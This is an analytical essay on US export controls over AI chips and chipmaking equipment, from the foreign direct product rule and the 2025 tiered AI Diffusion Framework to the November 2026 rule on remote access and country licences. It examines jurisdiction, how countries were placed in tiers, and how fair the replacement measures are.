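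The December 2024 rules on chipmaking equipment largely exempted the 33 countries in BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*. BIS said it exempted them because their governments belonged to multilateral export control groups, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, and had the legal authority to control the most important equipment. A government could meet this condition without having controls in force. All 33 countries were on A:5, the list of favoured partners. The only A:5 countries left out were Argentina, India, South Korea and Turkey. All four belong to Wassenaar, so membership does not explain their omission. Perhaps BIS doubted that they had the necessary legal authority.

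One of the two new rules covered the most sensitive equipment going to D:5 countries and Macau. Countries outside the 33 could still gain an exemption from this rule by adopting equivalent controls, and their exporters then did not need a US licence. The other rule, for sales to listed Chinese chip factories, was in effect tiered. Exporters in the four remaining A:5 countries generally needed a licence for only one category of equipment, and only if their own government did not control it, while a Malaysian or Taiwanese company needed one for many more categories.

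| Exporter's or buyer's country | Exempt from the Russia rules | Exempt from the December 2024 equipment rules | Tier 1 for AI chips, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poland, Switzerland | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea, Taiwan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyprus, Malta | Yes | No | No |
| India, Turkey | No | No | No |

Of the 33 countries exempted in December 2024, 17 were in Tier 2 six weeks later. The two decisions may be consistent, because the FDPR exemptions concern whether a government will stop its own companies from exporting to Russia or China, while the tiers concerned how many chips a country could receive. Still, BIS considered Poland's export controls good enough to leave Polish equipment makers largely to the Polish authorities, so one might expect it to take the same controls into account when considering whether chips sent to Poland would stay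 there.

The AI chip rule itself has no list of exempt exporting countries, so a chip made in Taiwan with American equipment remains subject to US rules, however strict Taiwan's own controls are.

### The dispute over jurisdiction

International law generally lets a state regulate conduct abroad only if the state has a recognised link to that conduct. The most familiar link is territory, but no part of the Munich company's sale takes place in the United States. Another is nationality, since a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are, but the designer, the factory and the buyer are all foreign. The FDPR in effect treats the etching machine, and every chip it helps to make, as having US nationality.

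Two other principles give the United States a stronger legal argument. Under the effects doctrine, a state may act against foreign conduct that causes substantial harm on its territory. American courts have used it against foreign price-fixing cartels. The protective principle covers threats to a state's security or basic functions, such as espionage and counterfeiting, even before any damage occurs. Either could plausibly support a rule against selling AI chips to a Chinese weapons laboratory, but it is much harder to use them to justify US authority over a shipment to a bank in Kuala Lumpur or a university in Nairobi.

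European governments made most of these objections in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop foreign companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The ban covered foreign subsidiaries of American companies and foreign manufacturers using American technology under licence. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their presence abroad gave the United States no authority over the people who held them. Britain and France ordered companies to deliver the equipment despite the ban.

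A Dutch court considered the question that September in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles v. Sensor Nederland*. Because of the ban, Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, had refused to deliver seismic instruments bound for the Soviet Union. The court ordered Sensor to deliver the instruments. It found that Sensor was Dutch whoever owned it, that the American foreign policy interest did not fall under the protective principle, and that the sale would have no direct and unlawful effect in the United States. Reagan lifted the ban in November.

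The decision came from a lower court in urgent proceedings, and a judge could decide that it doesn't apply to the chip rules. BIS connects AI chips to weapons design, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, which gives it a better security argument than Reagan had for the pipeline sanctions. But the US argument based on nationality is weaker now, because Sensor had an American owner, while the Munich company's only connection to the United States is a machine in someone else's factory.

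China calls such rules "long-arm jurisdiction". In January 2021 its commerce ministry gave itself the power to forbid compliance with foreign laws that improperly restrict Chinese trade with other countries. The ministry condemned the December 2024 rules as interference in that trade. However, losing American supplies would hurt a Taiwanese or Dutch manufacturer more than an order from Beijing would.

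The United States replies that access to its technology is conditional. A foreign factory may use American machines, but not to make things that the United States would refuse to sell to the same buyer. BIS likewise presented the December 2024 rules as extending to foreign-made equipment the restrictions that already covered equipment from the United States. In its press release for the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) calls the chips "sensitive American technology". Applying the FDPR would stretch that description to cover a chip designed in Germany and made in Taiwan.

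Conditions are easiest to defend when the buyer knows them in advance. A Taiwanese factory that orders an American etching machine today knows the conditions, but one that bought its machine in 2015 did not agree to the 2025 rule unless its contract included a promise to obey future US export law. The European Community also objected to such promises in 1982, arguing that the United States was using private contracts to enlist foreign companies in its own policy. In practice the factory has little choice but to comply, since it needs spare parts, software updates and eventually new machines. The United States could block exports of all of these from its own territory without claiming any authority over Taiwan.

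If the United States may refuse to supply a factory at all, it seems odd that it may not supply the factory on conditions. This is probably the best argument for the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), but other countries can make it too. In October 2025 China announced licensing rules for some foreign-made goods that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese rare-earth technology. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, denounced the rules as a grab for power over global supply chains, and at the end of that month China agreed to suspend them for a year. Anyone who thinks the right to refuse supply justifies the American rule needs a reason why it would not also justify the Chinese ones. A difference in purpose might be such a reason, but then the justification would rest on purpose rather than on where the technology came from.

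### Closing the market

If American law applied only to American companies' own products, a Malaysian buyer who could not get Nvidia's chips might buy from the company in Munich. The FDPR can block such a sale because almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found American tools, or foreign tools derived from American technology, to be so common that exporters could presume any integrated circuit had been made with at least one. Its earlier rule on Belarus also cited the "global prevalence" of American software, technology and equipment. BIS had an interest in a broad presumption. But three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are among the world's largest makers of chipmaking equipment, and it would be very hard to run a modern factory with no equipment from any of the three.

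Chinese manufacturers are the main remaining sellers, and US export controls may apply even to their chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably been designed or made in breach of those controls, so companies using them anywhere in the world risked penalties.

Control over foreign-made chips weakens a common defence of ranking countries, that the United States, like any seller, may choose its customers. This defence works fairly well for chips that American companies design and sell, but less well when BIS can stop a German company from selling, a Taiwanese factory from manufacturing and a Malaysian company from buying. A defender can answer that all of those chips depend on an American machine, so the United States is still only deciding how others use its technology. Even if that is right, the Malaysian company still cannot buy the chips elsewhere. A low-ranked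 country loses more than access to one supplier, so the reasons for ranking it low have to be correspondingly stronger.

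## Did the placement of countries follow the reasons given for it?

BIS gave two criteria for Tier 1 in the preamble to its January 2025 rule. A country's government had to have "implemented measures to prevent diversion of advanced technologies". The country also needed "an ecosystem that will enable and encourage firms to use advanced AI models" in ways that served the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States, its allies and its partners. BIS judged that 18 partners met both criteria: ten EU members (including Germany, Ireland and Spain), Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

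BIS did not explain how it had applied the criteria to any particular country. It also worded the ecosystem criterion in two ways. The part of the preamble on model weights requires the ecosystem to encourage uses of AI that "may have significant economic benefits" and does not mention foreign policy. An Israeli company that sells medical software around the world would help Israel meet this economic version, but would not obviously help it meet the version that mentions foreign policy.

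### Applying the criteria

The diversion criterion is the easier one to check, because BIS had already made a similar judgment when it exempted countries with matching controls from the Russia version of the FDPR. All 18 partners had committed to those controls, but so had 20 countries outside Tier 1, including Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Russia policy may help explain why Israel, India, Singapore and Malaysia were left out of Tier 1, but it cannot explain Portugal's exclusion.

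BIS may have used a narrower criterion. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, suggests that Washington believed the Tier 2 countries had not yet adopted the kind of controls on AI chips and computing power that Tier 1 had. That explanation fits Malaysia well enough but fits the EU badly, because the EU has a single list of controlled goods for all its members, so Poland and Germany start from the same rules. Some members add items of their own, and each enforces the rules itself, so BIS could have found real differences between them, but it did not publish any.

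The ecosystem criterion is harder to test because BIS gave no measure of an ecosystem. It is difficult to see how New Zealand passes the economic version and Israel fails it, since Israel has a much larger AI industry and Nvidia designs networking chips there. The foreign policy version might exclude Switzerland for being neutral, but Ireland is also neutral and was placed in the top tier.

### What predicts the list better

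The table compares nine countries on several other possible explanations for their placement. The export control regimes are the four groups in which governments coordinate their controls: the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons.

| Country | Tier | NATO | EU | Export control regimes (of 4) | Exempt from the Russia rules |
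|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | Yes | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Ireland | 1 | No | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Taiwan | 1 | No | No | 0 | Yes |
| Poland | 2 | Yes | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Portugal | 2 | Yes | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Switzerland | 2 | No | No | 4 | Yes |
| India | 2 | No | No | 3 | No |
| Israel | 2 | No | No | 0 | No |
| Singapore | 2 | No | No | 0 | No |

Germany, Poland and Portugal have identical entries, but only Germany was in Tier 1. Taiwan belongs to none of the four regimes, mainly because most governments do not recognise it as a state, so its membership record is weak evidence about its export controls.

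The next table compares each group's full membership with Tier 1, excluding the United States. A group that predicted Tier 1 perfectly would include all 18 partners and no other countries.

| Group | Tier 1 partners in the group (of 18) | Group members outside Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | 12 | 19 |
| European Union | 10 | 17 |
| BIS's A:5 list, in January 2025 | 17 | 20 |
| All four export control regimes | 17 | 12 |
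| Countries exempt from the Russia rules | 18 | 20 |
| "Fourteen Eyes" intelligence group | 13 | 0 |

Tier 1 most closely matches a group that BIS never mentioned. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe 14 countries whose intelligence agencies cooperate on intercepted communications, and all 14 were in Tier 1. They are the Five Eyes (the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) and nine countries in western Europe.

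That leaves five partners to explain. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are central to making AI chips. Finland joined NATO in 2023. Ireland belongs to no military alliance, but many American technology companies have their European headquarters and large data centres there. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains the list similarly, as the Five Eyes, major partners in the AI supply chain and "close NATO allies". That explanation depends heavily on the word "close", since Spain qualified and Portugal, a founding member of NATO, did not.

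A role in the chip supply chain does not explain the list on its own. It explains why the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, is included, but not why Norway or New Zealand is. It would also be a reason to include Malaysia, which tests and packages roughly 13% of the world's chips.

A record of diversion does not explain the placements any better. Singapore and Malaysia had appeared in reports of smuggling, but Taiwan was in Tier 1 a few months after chips made by TSMC were found in a Huawei processor. TSMC had alerted the US government to the case. Carnegie later judged that Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland posed a low smuggling risk.

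None of this proves that officials had intelligence ties in mind. Three explanations and a couple of exceptions can fit almost any list of 18 countries. The intelligence explanation also works poorly in Asia, where the Snowden documents describe a Pacific group that included India, Singapore and Thailand. The members of the Fourteen Eyes are mostly rich, long-standing Western allies, so an official who listed the governments Washington trusted most would have produced much the same list.

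That kind of trust is somewhat relevant to diversion, because agencies that already share intelligence can warn each other about a suspicious shipment. But it was not the reason BIS gave. It is also a poor reason to give a government that wants to move up a tier. Portugal, for example, can tighten its export controls, but it cannot create a closer relationship with the United States by passing laws.

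### The split in the European single market

The placement of 17 EU members outside Tier 1 is the hardest to defend. These 17 included every country that had joined the EU since 2004, as Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) point out in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, a paper for the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). The other four were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal.

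Most accounts put all 17 in Tier 2, but Gibson Dunn lists Cyprus in Tier 3 because it was in Country Group D:5. The 2023 rules had exempted D:5 countries that were also on one of the favoured A lists, whereas the Framework's presumption of denial for D:5 had no such exception. On that reading, a Cypriot university's order for a single H100 would have faced the same review policy as a Chinese university's.

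EU law normally lets a company in Munich send an AI chip to Warsaw without a licence. Under the certificate that Tier 1 buyers had to sign, the same company would have needed BIS's permission. The United States would in effect have created a trade barrier between EU members, which had spent decades removing such barriers.

Putting Germany and Poland in different tiers would not have been very useful for stopping smugglers. If Polish enforcement were weak, someone could buy chips in Germany, drive them to Poland and ship them to China from there. A weak customs service in one country is therefore a reason to worry about chips throughout the single market. The buyer's certificate would have deterred honest companies, but a smuggler could have lied on it.

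A defender could reply that EU members differ in their relations with China as well as in their customs services. Hungary had courted Chinese investment and welcomed Huawei, and a requirement to treat all 27 members alike would have forced BIS to admit Hungary or exclude Germany. That is a reasonable argument for looking closely at Hungary, but it doesn't justify excluding Lithuania, which had put up with a Chinese trade boycott after letting Taiwan open an office under its own name.

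The division also separated countries working on joint projects. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the controls could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers. A month before the rule, the EU had chosen seven sites for "AI factories", centres built around supercomputers, including one in Greece and one in Luxembourg.

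### What governments objected to

The European Commission responded on the day BIS announced the rule. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* expressed concern about restrictions on "selected EU Member States and their companies". The commissioners argued that selling chips to the EU without limits was in America's interest, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". This amounts to a case for putting the whole EU in Tier 1, but it doesn't address whether any other countries belong there.

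Members of the European Parliament took a similar position. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), they asked the Commission how it would respond to a decision that divided member states into tiers and endangered a common European approach to AI. In Poland, PISM warned that the limits could set back the country's digital strategy for 2035 and leave Tier 2 countries dependent on imported models. It also expected tension within the EU over unequal access.

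India and Israel complained about their exclusion from Tier 1, the most favoured group, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). India could point to the Bureau of Industry and Security's own rules on crime-control items, such as police equipment, which allow wider use of licence exceptions for Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand and NATO members than for other countries. Of the four countries named in those rules, only India was not in Tier 1.

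All of these objected to a particular country's rank. Switzerland could have made a similar objection, because it belonged to all four export control regimes and BIS had accepted its controls on Russia. Malaysia had a weaker claim under either of BIS's criteria, so it had much less to gain from disputing its rank. It would have done better to argue against country caps altogether.

China's commerce ministry attacked the whole system, calling the rule an abuse of export controls and a violation of international trade rules. But China was the main target of the controls and would have had reason to condemn almost any version of them. The Carnegie Endowment expected a more general complaint from elsewhere, that the United States was imposing its own values and entrenching the dominance of its technology companies. Nvidia and Oracle also opposed the whole rule, but mainly because they feared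 losing sales to Chinese competitors.

The complaints about rank are weak evidence that governments accepted ranking, because a government asking Washington for better treatment has a reason not to denounce the system. Still, none of the complaints from Brussels, Delhi or Jerusalem would have helped Kenya.

### The case for a short list

The exclusions are hard to justify on the grounds that any list of 18 countries would leave another with a grievance. If BIS had admitted Portugal, Slovenia would have asked why it was still outside. That is a fair answer to a country that narrowly misses a standard, but BIS never published a standard that Portugal had narrowly missed. It is also hard to regard the 17 EU members left out, of 27, as a few unlucky cases near the line.

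A better argument for a short list is that Tier 1 buyers only had to sign the certificate, so each country BIS added would have brought in more buyers whom no official had vetted. BIS held that some risk of theft or diversion remained even with a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. It was especially concerned about the largest and most advanced models, where a single theft could do lasting damage.

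The Framework's wider aim of keeping frontier training in a few countries also required a short list. BIS presented its two criteria as qualifications that any number of countries could in principle meet. But if the purpose was to limit how many countries could host frontier training, a country could meet both and still have to be left off.

A standard set of tiers also saved time. The Carnegie Endowment describes how the Emirati company G42 obtained Nvidia chips under the 2023 rules after months of negotiations. During these, G42 gave up its Chinese investments, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. Repeating this for every country and every large order would have overwhelmed officials. This supports general rules, though it does not help to decide which tier each country should be in.

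### Contesting a placement and moving up

Defenders could also say that Tier 2 treatment was not final, because governments could negotiate for up to double the allocation. Licence applicants who wanted more chips than the allocation allowed were supposed to name foreign officials with whom Washington could negotiate. BIS and three other departments would have reviewed the allocations every year.

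These provisions concerned how many chips a Tier 2 country could have. None offered a route into Tier 1 or named reforms that would have earned the move. No government had obtained the higher allocation by late July, when CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), still listed no qualifying countries. This is not strong evidence that the offer was hollow, because governments had little reason to negotiate after BIS's retreat in May.

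Countries had no formal way to appeal a placement either. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and consider comments before adopting it, and blocks most lawsuits of the kind Americans bring against other regulations. BIS invited comments after publication, and its record of the rule shows 67 by the mid-May deadline. A foreign government could have sent one, but BIS did not have to reconsider that government's tier in response.

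A foreign company on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist, can formally ask a committee of officials to take it off, but Portugal had no equivalent way to contest its placement.

BIS gave reasons for its list, but they were too general to show a government what it had failed to do. Some of the evidence may have been secret, since BIS had consulted the intelligence agencies. The need for secrecy could justify withholding a source or a particular case of smuggling, but it is a weaker excuse for not telling a friendly government which of its laws fell short.

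### Carnegie's revised tiers

In May 2025, when the rule was about to be withdrawn, the Carnegie Endowment published a proposal to keep the tiers but change which countries were in them. The proposal would have moved up Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole of the EU. It argued that these countries posed low risks and were important markets for American cloud companies, and that shutting partners out seriously harmed diplomatic relations. India would have stayed in the middle group but received a larger allocation because of its size and strategic importance.

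Their main argument for tiers was that smugglers move elsewhere when sales to one region are restricted. Since the 2023 rules restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia, smuggling had appeared in Southeast Asia. If Washington now restricted Malaysia and Thailand, smuggling might shift to India or Latin America, and officials would keep adding countries to the list indefinitely. Rules that already covered the whole middle group would avoid this. But such rules also restrict many countries that have no smuggling problem, in case one develops.

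The proposal was more generous to Tier 2 in some ways and stricter in others. It would have cut the number of chips each company could buy without a licence from about 1,700 H100s a year to about 300, because buyers might set up several shell organisations and collect the allowance for each. The limit would then have doubled annually for three years, reaching 2,400. But the proposal would have dropped the 7% limit on trusted cloud companies in any one Tier 2 country, which, according to Carnegie, did little for security on top of the other requirements.

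They also wanted Washington to state openly that a country could move up, partly to counter the impression that it meant to exclude the Global South for good. But they advised against specifying which reforms would be enough, so that the United States could keep its bargaining power. This would have been better than no route, but a government would still not have known what promotion required until it had made an offer, and two governments with equally good controls might have had to make different concessions.

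In its Russia rules, BIS had already published a condition and exempted the countries that met it. Carnegie's enlarged Tier 1 would have had 38 members besides the United States, the same countries as the Russia exemption list except that Israel replaced Liechtenstein. For every country Carnegie wanted to promote except Israel, BIS could have cited export controls it had already accepted.

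## What replaced the tiers, and is it less discriminatory?

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Framework. It said the Framework would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status", a complaint foreign governments had been making since January. BIS also said the rule would burden companies and hold back American innovation. According to Morrison Foerster, the decision came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

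BIS promised American technology to trusted countries and none to adversaries, so officials would still have to decide which countries to trust. It did not say that countries should have equal access. The complaint about second-tier status was mainly diplomatic, since a public ranking is insulting to governments placed low in it. Washington could avoid the insult by ranking countries less openly, and it mostly did so for the next eighteen months.

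Some of the text that BIS left in the regulations after the withdrawal restated older policy, and Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity about whether those parts still applied. One of them was the headquarters test, which BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring. By then, a supplier to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia had gone a year without a clear answer on whether the test applied.

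### Deals with the Gulf states

President Trump toured the Gulf in the week of the withdrawal. On 13 May Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Two days later the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building there.

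The licences came more slowly and were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting conditions. Measured by TPP, that equals about 133,000 H100s per company, which falls between the Framework's ceilings for a national validated end user at the end of 2025 and the end of 2026. The process had changed, but the two companies did not get far more chips than vetting under the old rule might have given them.

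A good argument for negotiating with one government about one company is that officials can look at that company's owners, suppliers and customers and set conditions to match, instead of guessing from its nationality. A flat quota for every country from India to Malta is set without this information.

But a negotiation can cover matters unrelated to the risk of diversion. The Emirates pledged in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Bloomberg reported that in October Commerce approved the first chip licences under the agreement, after Abu Dhabi had made plans for matching investment. An Emirati investment in an American factory does nothing to stop a chip from leaving Abu Dhabi for Shenzhen. If such investment helps to secure a licence, a poorer country with equally good customs controls is at a disadvantage unrelated to risk.

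Private deals also invite suspicion that officials cannot easily dispel. In September 2025 the *New York Times* reported that, two weeks before the chip agreement, an Emirati state-backed investment firm had committed to use $2 billion of a digital currency issued by the Trump family's crypto company. The newspaper found no evidence that either side had offered one transaction in return for the other. But the two governments have published little of what they agreed, so it is hard for outsiders to judge what the chips were exchanged for.

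Chip controls also came up in trade talks. In October 2025, Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that dealt mainly with tariffs but committed Malaysia to cooperate on export controls. Malaysia had required a permit to export or transship American AI chips since July.

### Sales to China and a draft for the world

In January 2026 the United States made it easier to sell some chips to China, the main target of its controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit. The most important chip to qualify was Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory.

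The rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) sets several conditions for exporters. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, with enough supply there, and making it for China must not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. The Chinese recipient must show adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips to verify their performance. An exporter may ship to China no more than half as much of a product, measured by TPP, as it ships to American customers. If Nvidia sold 400,000 H200s in the United States, it could seek licences to ship up to 200,000 to China, four times what the Framework would have allotted to Poland under ordinary licences over three years.

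Only some of these conditions concern what a Chinese buyer might do with the chips. The supply conditions protect American customers' priority in getting chips, and the testing requirement also helps the government raise revenue. Trump said in December 2025 that the government would take 25% of the revenue from H200 sales to China, and in January he imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to a foreign buyer.

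The administration argues that selling China older chips keeps its developers dependent on American technology and takes business from Huawei. That may be right as strategy, but the result is odd for the other countries in D:5, because BIS changed the policy only for China and Macau. A company in Shanghai ordering H200s now gets case-by-case review, while a university in Haiti ordering the same chips still faces a presumption of denial. Nobody has argued that Haiti is the more dangerous destination, but it is a smaller market and has less to bargain with.

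In spring 2026 news agencies reported that Commerce was drafting a rule that would again require licences for AI chips worldwide. Larger orders would have faced stricter conditions, and for the largest clusters host governments would reportedly have had to give security assurances and invest in American AI. Commerce denied that the Framework's tiers would return. On the reported terms the denial was largely accurate, because the draft sorted orders by size and so treated Polish and German buyers alike. But few governments could have met the investment condition, so it would have brought back inequality in another form. The rule BIS issued that November included no such worldwide requirement.

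### The June 2026 model directive

The government made a much simpler distinction in June 2026, when a directive required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's AI models. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, and later restored access.

US export law defines a foreign person by citizenship or immigration status, regardless of location. Citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee protection are not foreign persons, and almost everyone else is. An Indian engineer on a work visa in California would therefore have needed a licence to use the models, but an American living in Moscow would not. A company that sells access to a model over the internet usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but it seldom knows each user's citizenship. A business customer may also give a thousand employees access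 through one account. The company can comply immediately only by checking every user's papers or closing the service.

The directive treated all foreign countries alike. British and Russian users were in the same position, so no government could complain that the United States had favoured its neighbour. But it is hard to call this fairer, because nationality alone is a very poor guide to what somebody will do with a model, and the tiers, for all their faults, at least distinguished a close ally's citizens from an adversary's. The episode also suggests a practical limit on restricting access by nationality, since Americans lost access too.

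### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had written the rule that finally removed the Framework and had directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

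The replacement has two main parts, which work on different principles. One depends on who uses the chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that are based, or have an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. That is about 760 H100s, or 200 GB300s, which would fit in three of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks. Officials review these applications case by case.

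Chinese companies had been able to rent such chips legally. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a BIS opinion of January 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Shanghai company that could not have H100s shipped to it could rent them in a Johor data centre and use them remotely. BIS calls the new control a logical extension of the headquarters test, which already applied to chips that such companies bought.

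The threshold is low compared with frontier training. At full speed, 760 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. But it is high enough to let a Chinese business rent chips for ordinary work without a licence. The limit also applies across "linked data centres", to stop customers from staying under it by renting a few hundred chips in each of several places. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Unlinked facilities could each serve a Chinese customer up to the limit. They would be of little use for training one large model, but each could run a finished one.

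The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for Malaysian customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes contestable claims about the legal status of deployments that predate the rule. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions therefore has some reason to worry about its past contracts as well as its future ones.

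BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat. The exemption matters a lot to Chinese online shops and social media companies, which run these systems on a huge scale.

The other main part requires exporters to get a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. None of the five was on the 2023 lists of countries that required a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also restored the older requirements for the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, so Saudi Arabia and Vietnam are back on the 2023 lists. Singapore now faces much the same licence requirement as those two, although it belongs to the moderately favoured A:6 group.

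Exports to the five countries need no licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is based in the United States. In return, the exporter must report the transactions to BIS, according to Morrison Foerster. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) describes monthly reports that list the equipment, its processing power, the quantities and the parties involved.

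The table shows what this does to an order of 5,000 H100s for a data centre in Malaysia.

| Buyer based in | Under the Framework | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Licence within the country's allocation, or national validation | Licence |
| Germany | Licence within the country's allocation, or universal validation | Licence |
| United States | Licence within the country's allocation, or universal validation | No licence, but regular reports |
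| China | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Licence |

Under the Framework, a German and an American cloud company could have built in Malaysia on nearly the same terms. Now the German company is in the same position as its Malaysian competitor, and the favoured group has shrunk from nineteen countries to just the United States. American companies also avoid the Framework's limits on how much of their computing power they could place abroad.

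BIS could defend the exemption on the grounds that its investigators and US courts can easily reach American parent companies, which therefore risk more by passing chips on. These companies also remain subject to the remote-access control. But German and Japanese companies face enforcement at home, and many have American business to protect. If the exemption were about accountability, BIS could have offered it to any company that accepted the same reporting requirements and agreed to inspections. Limiting it to American-owned companies looks at least partly like industrial policy.

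The rule also affects companies that design their own chips. Since January 2025, chip factories and packaging companies have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. Stan reads the change as applying to the countries that now face a licence requirement, which would mean that a Singaporean or Brazilian start-up could find it harder to get its chips made in Taiwan, even those that have nothing to do with AI.

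BIS removed most of the Framework at the same time, including the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. It kept the exception for manufacturers, ACM, which matters to Malaysia's packaging plants. The small-order exception is gone, so a Malaysian university that could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence under the Framework now needs a licence to buy even one, although Malaysia no longer has a cap.

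### Why these five?

BIS gave diversion as its only reason for choosing the five countries. It calls their risk of diversion "higher-than-normal" in the summary of the rule and "unacceptable" a few pages later. These are different standards, because half of all countries could have an above-normal risk and most of those risks might still be acceptable.

Neither phrase comes with evidence about a particular country. Queiroz reports that BIS expressed concern about equipment reaching sensitive companies and countries without permission, but identified no Brazilian company or case of diversion in Brazil. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from a little-known outlet, also finds no country-by-country account. It notes that Singapore is a centre for distributing technology and that Malaysia and Thailand have complex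 electronics supply chains, but that none of this shows a government tolerating smugglers.

Readers can infer some of the reasons for including Southeast Asian countries. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company with a large data centre under construction in Malaysia, of passing on Nvidia chips. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) presents the rule as an attempt to close a loophole that Chinese companies had used. Rapid growth in data centres alone does not explain the choice, because India was also planning a lot of capacity and is not among the five.

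Brazil's treatment is the hardest to explain. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is a data-centre project for ByteDance's TikTok, under construction at the port of Pecém in the country's north-east. This is plausible but incomplete, because BIS exempted recommender systems, such as the one that chooses videos for TikTok's users, from the remote-access control. The project would worry Washington only if ByteDance also used it to train or run other models, and the remote-access control would already cover that use.

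The same point applies beyond Brazil. The control on remote access covers data centres everywhere, in Frankfurt as much as in Johor, and depends on who the customer is. If the main danger is that Chinese companies rent chips abroad, BIS had already dealt with it without naming any host country. The country licences add protection only against people who would lie about their customers or physically move the chips. They let officials examine a buyer before the chips arrive, which is useful when the buyer may be a front. But that would be useful in any country with weak enforcement, and nothing in the rule shows why it singles out these five.

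BIS has also given itself an easy way to add countries to the list, which could produce the ever-growing one that the Carnegie Endowment warned of in 2025. Before adding a country, the Commerce Secretary must consult either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so the State Department, which handles relations with the country, can be left out. BIS also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system, or penalties for the companies involved.

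### How the governments responded

On the day BIS published the text, Singapore's government said that the country has a strong rule of law and does not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It was already talking to US authorities about the details. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, thought the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom.

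Malaysia's government said on 12 November, before the rule appeared, that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of powerful chips, according to Park Ji-eun (2026), who cites Reuters on the Korean news site iNews24. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the American measures would reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centres across the region and would probably hit Malaysia hardest.

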